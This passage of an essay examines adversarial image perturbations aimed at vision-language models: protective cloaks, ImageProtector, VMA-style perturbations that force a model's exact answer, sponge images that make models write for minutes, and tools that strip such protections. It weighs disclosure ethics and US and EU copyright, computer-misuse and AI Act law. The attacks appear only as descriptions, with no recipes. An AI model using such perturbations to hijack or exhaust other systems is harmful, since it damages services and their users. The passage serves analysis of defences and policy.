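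ImageProtector's paper gives a potential user more information. Shao and colleagues disclose the method's main weaknesses and add that perturbations to protect audio and video remain unexplored. These points all concern how well the tool serves its user, and the limitations section doesn't mention people who rely on a model to describe pictures to them. The conclusion calls ImageProtector "a practical, front-line defense", which is too strong for a method that a little random noise defeats.

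Publishing a way to remove protection raises a similar question. Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the affected tools about their results before publication, and Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1. This follows the usual practice in computer security, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. But the practice works less well here, because a new version can't repair pictures already online. VMA poses the same problem, because the developers of an open model can train a more robust successor but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

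Secrecy wouldn't have helped the artists much either. Glaze's code wasn't public, so Hönig and colleagues used the released program without seeing how it worked. Their successful methods relied on techniques older than the protections, which an imitator could have found without reading any paper. Artists therefore learned more from the publication than imitators did.

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of both critical papers, wrote *Why I attack* after Ben Zhao, one of Glaze's developers, criticised him on a public chat server. Carlini admits that he attacks systems because he enjoys solving puzzles, and adds that someone can do this and still care about people. Motives are a poor guide to the effects of this work, whether the motive is Carlini's enjoyment of puzzles or, in VMA's case, a wish to protect paintings.

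Developers need to know that a faint change to an image can control a model's answer, and other groups can't test defences without a working attack. This is the best case for publishing VMA, and it doesn't depend on the method's protective use. The case is strong for a white-box method with published predecessors. But if a method could force exact sentences on commercial models, its authors should warn the companies before publishing and hold back the code until the companies have had time to respond, even if the method could also protect paintings.

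### Would American law back a perturbation?

Legal support could make even a weak perturbation useful. People can often get around a paywall, but doing so can be illegal. If the law treated a cloak or a hidden mark the same way, removing it would carry a legal risk even when it was technically easy.

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or symbols that refer to such information. Nobody may intentionally remove this information without permission if they know, or have reason to know, that removing it will help or hide an infringement. A successful plaintiff can claim $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

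A painter's name printed across her picture easily fits this definition, and a hidden watermark that decodes to her registration number probably does too. A random string that a model outputs when given the picture is a harder case because it refers to nothing a reader could look up, and a cloak contains no information at all. A perturbation that made models output a statement that the owner forbids AI use might count as stating terms, but only for people using a model on which it worked. These arguments rest on the statute's wording, and courts do not appear to have ruled on an adversarial perturbation.

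A person who removes the information is liable only if they knew or had reason to know that removing it would help infringement. In Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018), photographers sued a company whose software had dropped identifying data from their pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them because they hadn't shown that the company met this standard. A website that destroys a watermark by compressing a portrait would probably escape liability for the same reason. A company that ran a program like LightShed on pictures it knew to be protected would find it harder to argue that it didn't know.

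The owner also has to connect the removal of the mark to an infringement. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. If training on a picture is lawful, removing a mark in order to train on it doesn't help anyone infringe.

Zhang and colleagues list Andersen v. Stability AI, which artists filed in 2023, as a representative case on AI training. In 2024 the judge dismissed the artists' section 1202 claims because the generated pictures weren't identical to their works. Judges have disagreed on whether section 1202 requires identical copies, and the question reached the Ninth Circuit in a case against GitHub.

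Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. To qualify, the measure must ordinarily require some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access. A password fits this description, but a cloaked portrait does not fit it well, because anyone can open and view the file and the owner has no key to give to approved users.

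Two rulings on other technologies support the same conclusion. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2004), a federal appeals court held that a printer maker's authentication system didn't control access to a program that buyers could read directly from the printer's memory. In late 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated programs should avoid. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A cloak makes some models fail, which a robots.txt file can't do, so an owner could try to distinguish her case on that ground. She would have a better claim if she sent approved apps an unperturbed copy and kept it from everyone else.

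Another part of section 1201 covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. It bans supplying circumvention tools but not circumvention itself. ImageProtector doesn't stop anyone from copying a portrait, and asking a model where a photograph was taken is not clearly a use that copyright controls. A cloak that hinders an image generator from imitating a painting comes closer to being such a measure. But if courts treated it as one, researchers would be at risk, because publishing code for removing a cloak could count as supplying a circumvention tool.

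Copyright also fails to protect the person at risk in some of these cases, because the photographer normally owns the rights in a portrait. A sitter worried about exposing her address may therefore have no claim under either section.

### Sponge images and computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage to a protected computer without authorisation. Its definition of damage includes impairing the availability of a system or data, and almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. A sponge image is information, so the Act's wording seems to cover someone who uploads one to slow a service down.

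The closest ruling is Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union (2011). A union had flooded a building company with emails and phone calls, and a federal appeals court let the company's claim proceed because messages that reduce the owner's ability to use a system can cause damage. Courts do not appear to have applied this reasoning to a single image that makes a model write for 15 minutes.

The minimum loss is likely to be an obstacle for private victims, because a company that sues under the Act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. At 10 cents for each 10,000-token answer, it would take 50,000 answers for the extra tokens alone to cost that much. The shop whose monthly bill rose by $50 would lose $600 a year. However, losses under the Act also include the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and a few days of an engineer's time could cost more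 than $5,000.

A photographer who posted sponge images to punish snoopers would be in an awkward position, because she would have made them to tie up other people's computers. She could say that the snoopers chose to download and run the files, but that excuse generally doesn't protect people who post harmful files. A perturbation that causes a short refusal carries much less risk, since it leaves the machine working normally.

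### Reserving rights in Europe

European law gives owners a more direct way to object to AI training. The 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4, this permission doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content posted online. A reservation doesn't stop research organisations from mining works for scientific research, which Article 3 covers separately.

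An adversarial perturbation is a poor way to reserve rights in an image. A crawler that copies a portrait doesn't normally run a vision-language model on it first, and the stock refusal that the perturbation triggers doesn't mention the owner's rights. A hidden watermark with a public, standard decoder would be more likely to work, because any crawler could read it and the message could state the reservation. It would also survive when a website strips the file's metadata. But a mark that anyone can decode may be easier to remove or forge.

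The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. A Hamburg court ruled against him in 2024 because the copying served scientific research. It also suggested that a reservation of rights written in ordinary language on a website might be machine-readable. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but held that the reservation in this case hadn't been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The case didn't concern perturbations, but it implies that a court would consider what crawlers could read when the copy was made.

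The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technologies. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these obligations. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to following robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used by rights holders. No adversarial perturbation meets that description today. An owner who wants a reservation to count should therefore use robots.txt or recognised metadata, and treat a perturbation as an addition.

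The code contains a second commitment that could help protectors: signatories promise not to circumvent "effective technological measures" when they crawl the web. The term comes from a 2001 directive, which covers access controls and protection processes such as "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work". A perturbation is a transformation of the work, so the European wording suits a cloak better than the American wording does. However, the directive also requires that the measure achieve its protective aim, and a company could point to the experiments in which noise or upscaling removed the protection. No court has ruled on this argument either.

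Other parts of the AI Act work against protective perturbations. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, credit and policing, to have measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and it names adversarial examples. It makes no exception for pictures that their owners have altered to protect themselves. Once these duties apply, a company that makes its model ignore such a perturbation may be doing what the law requires.
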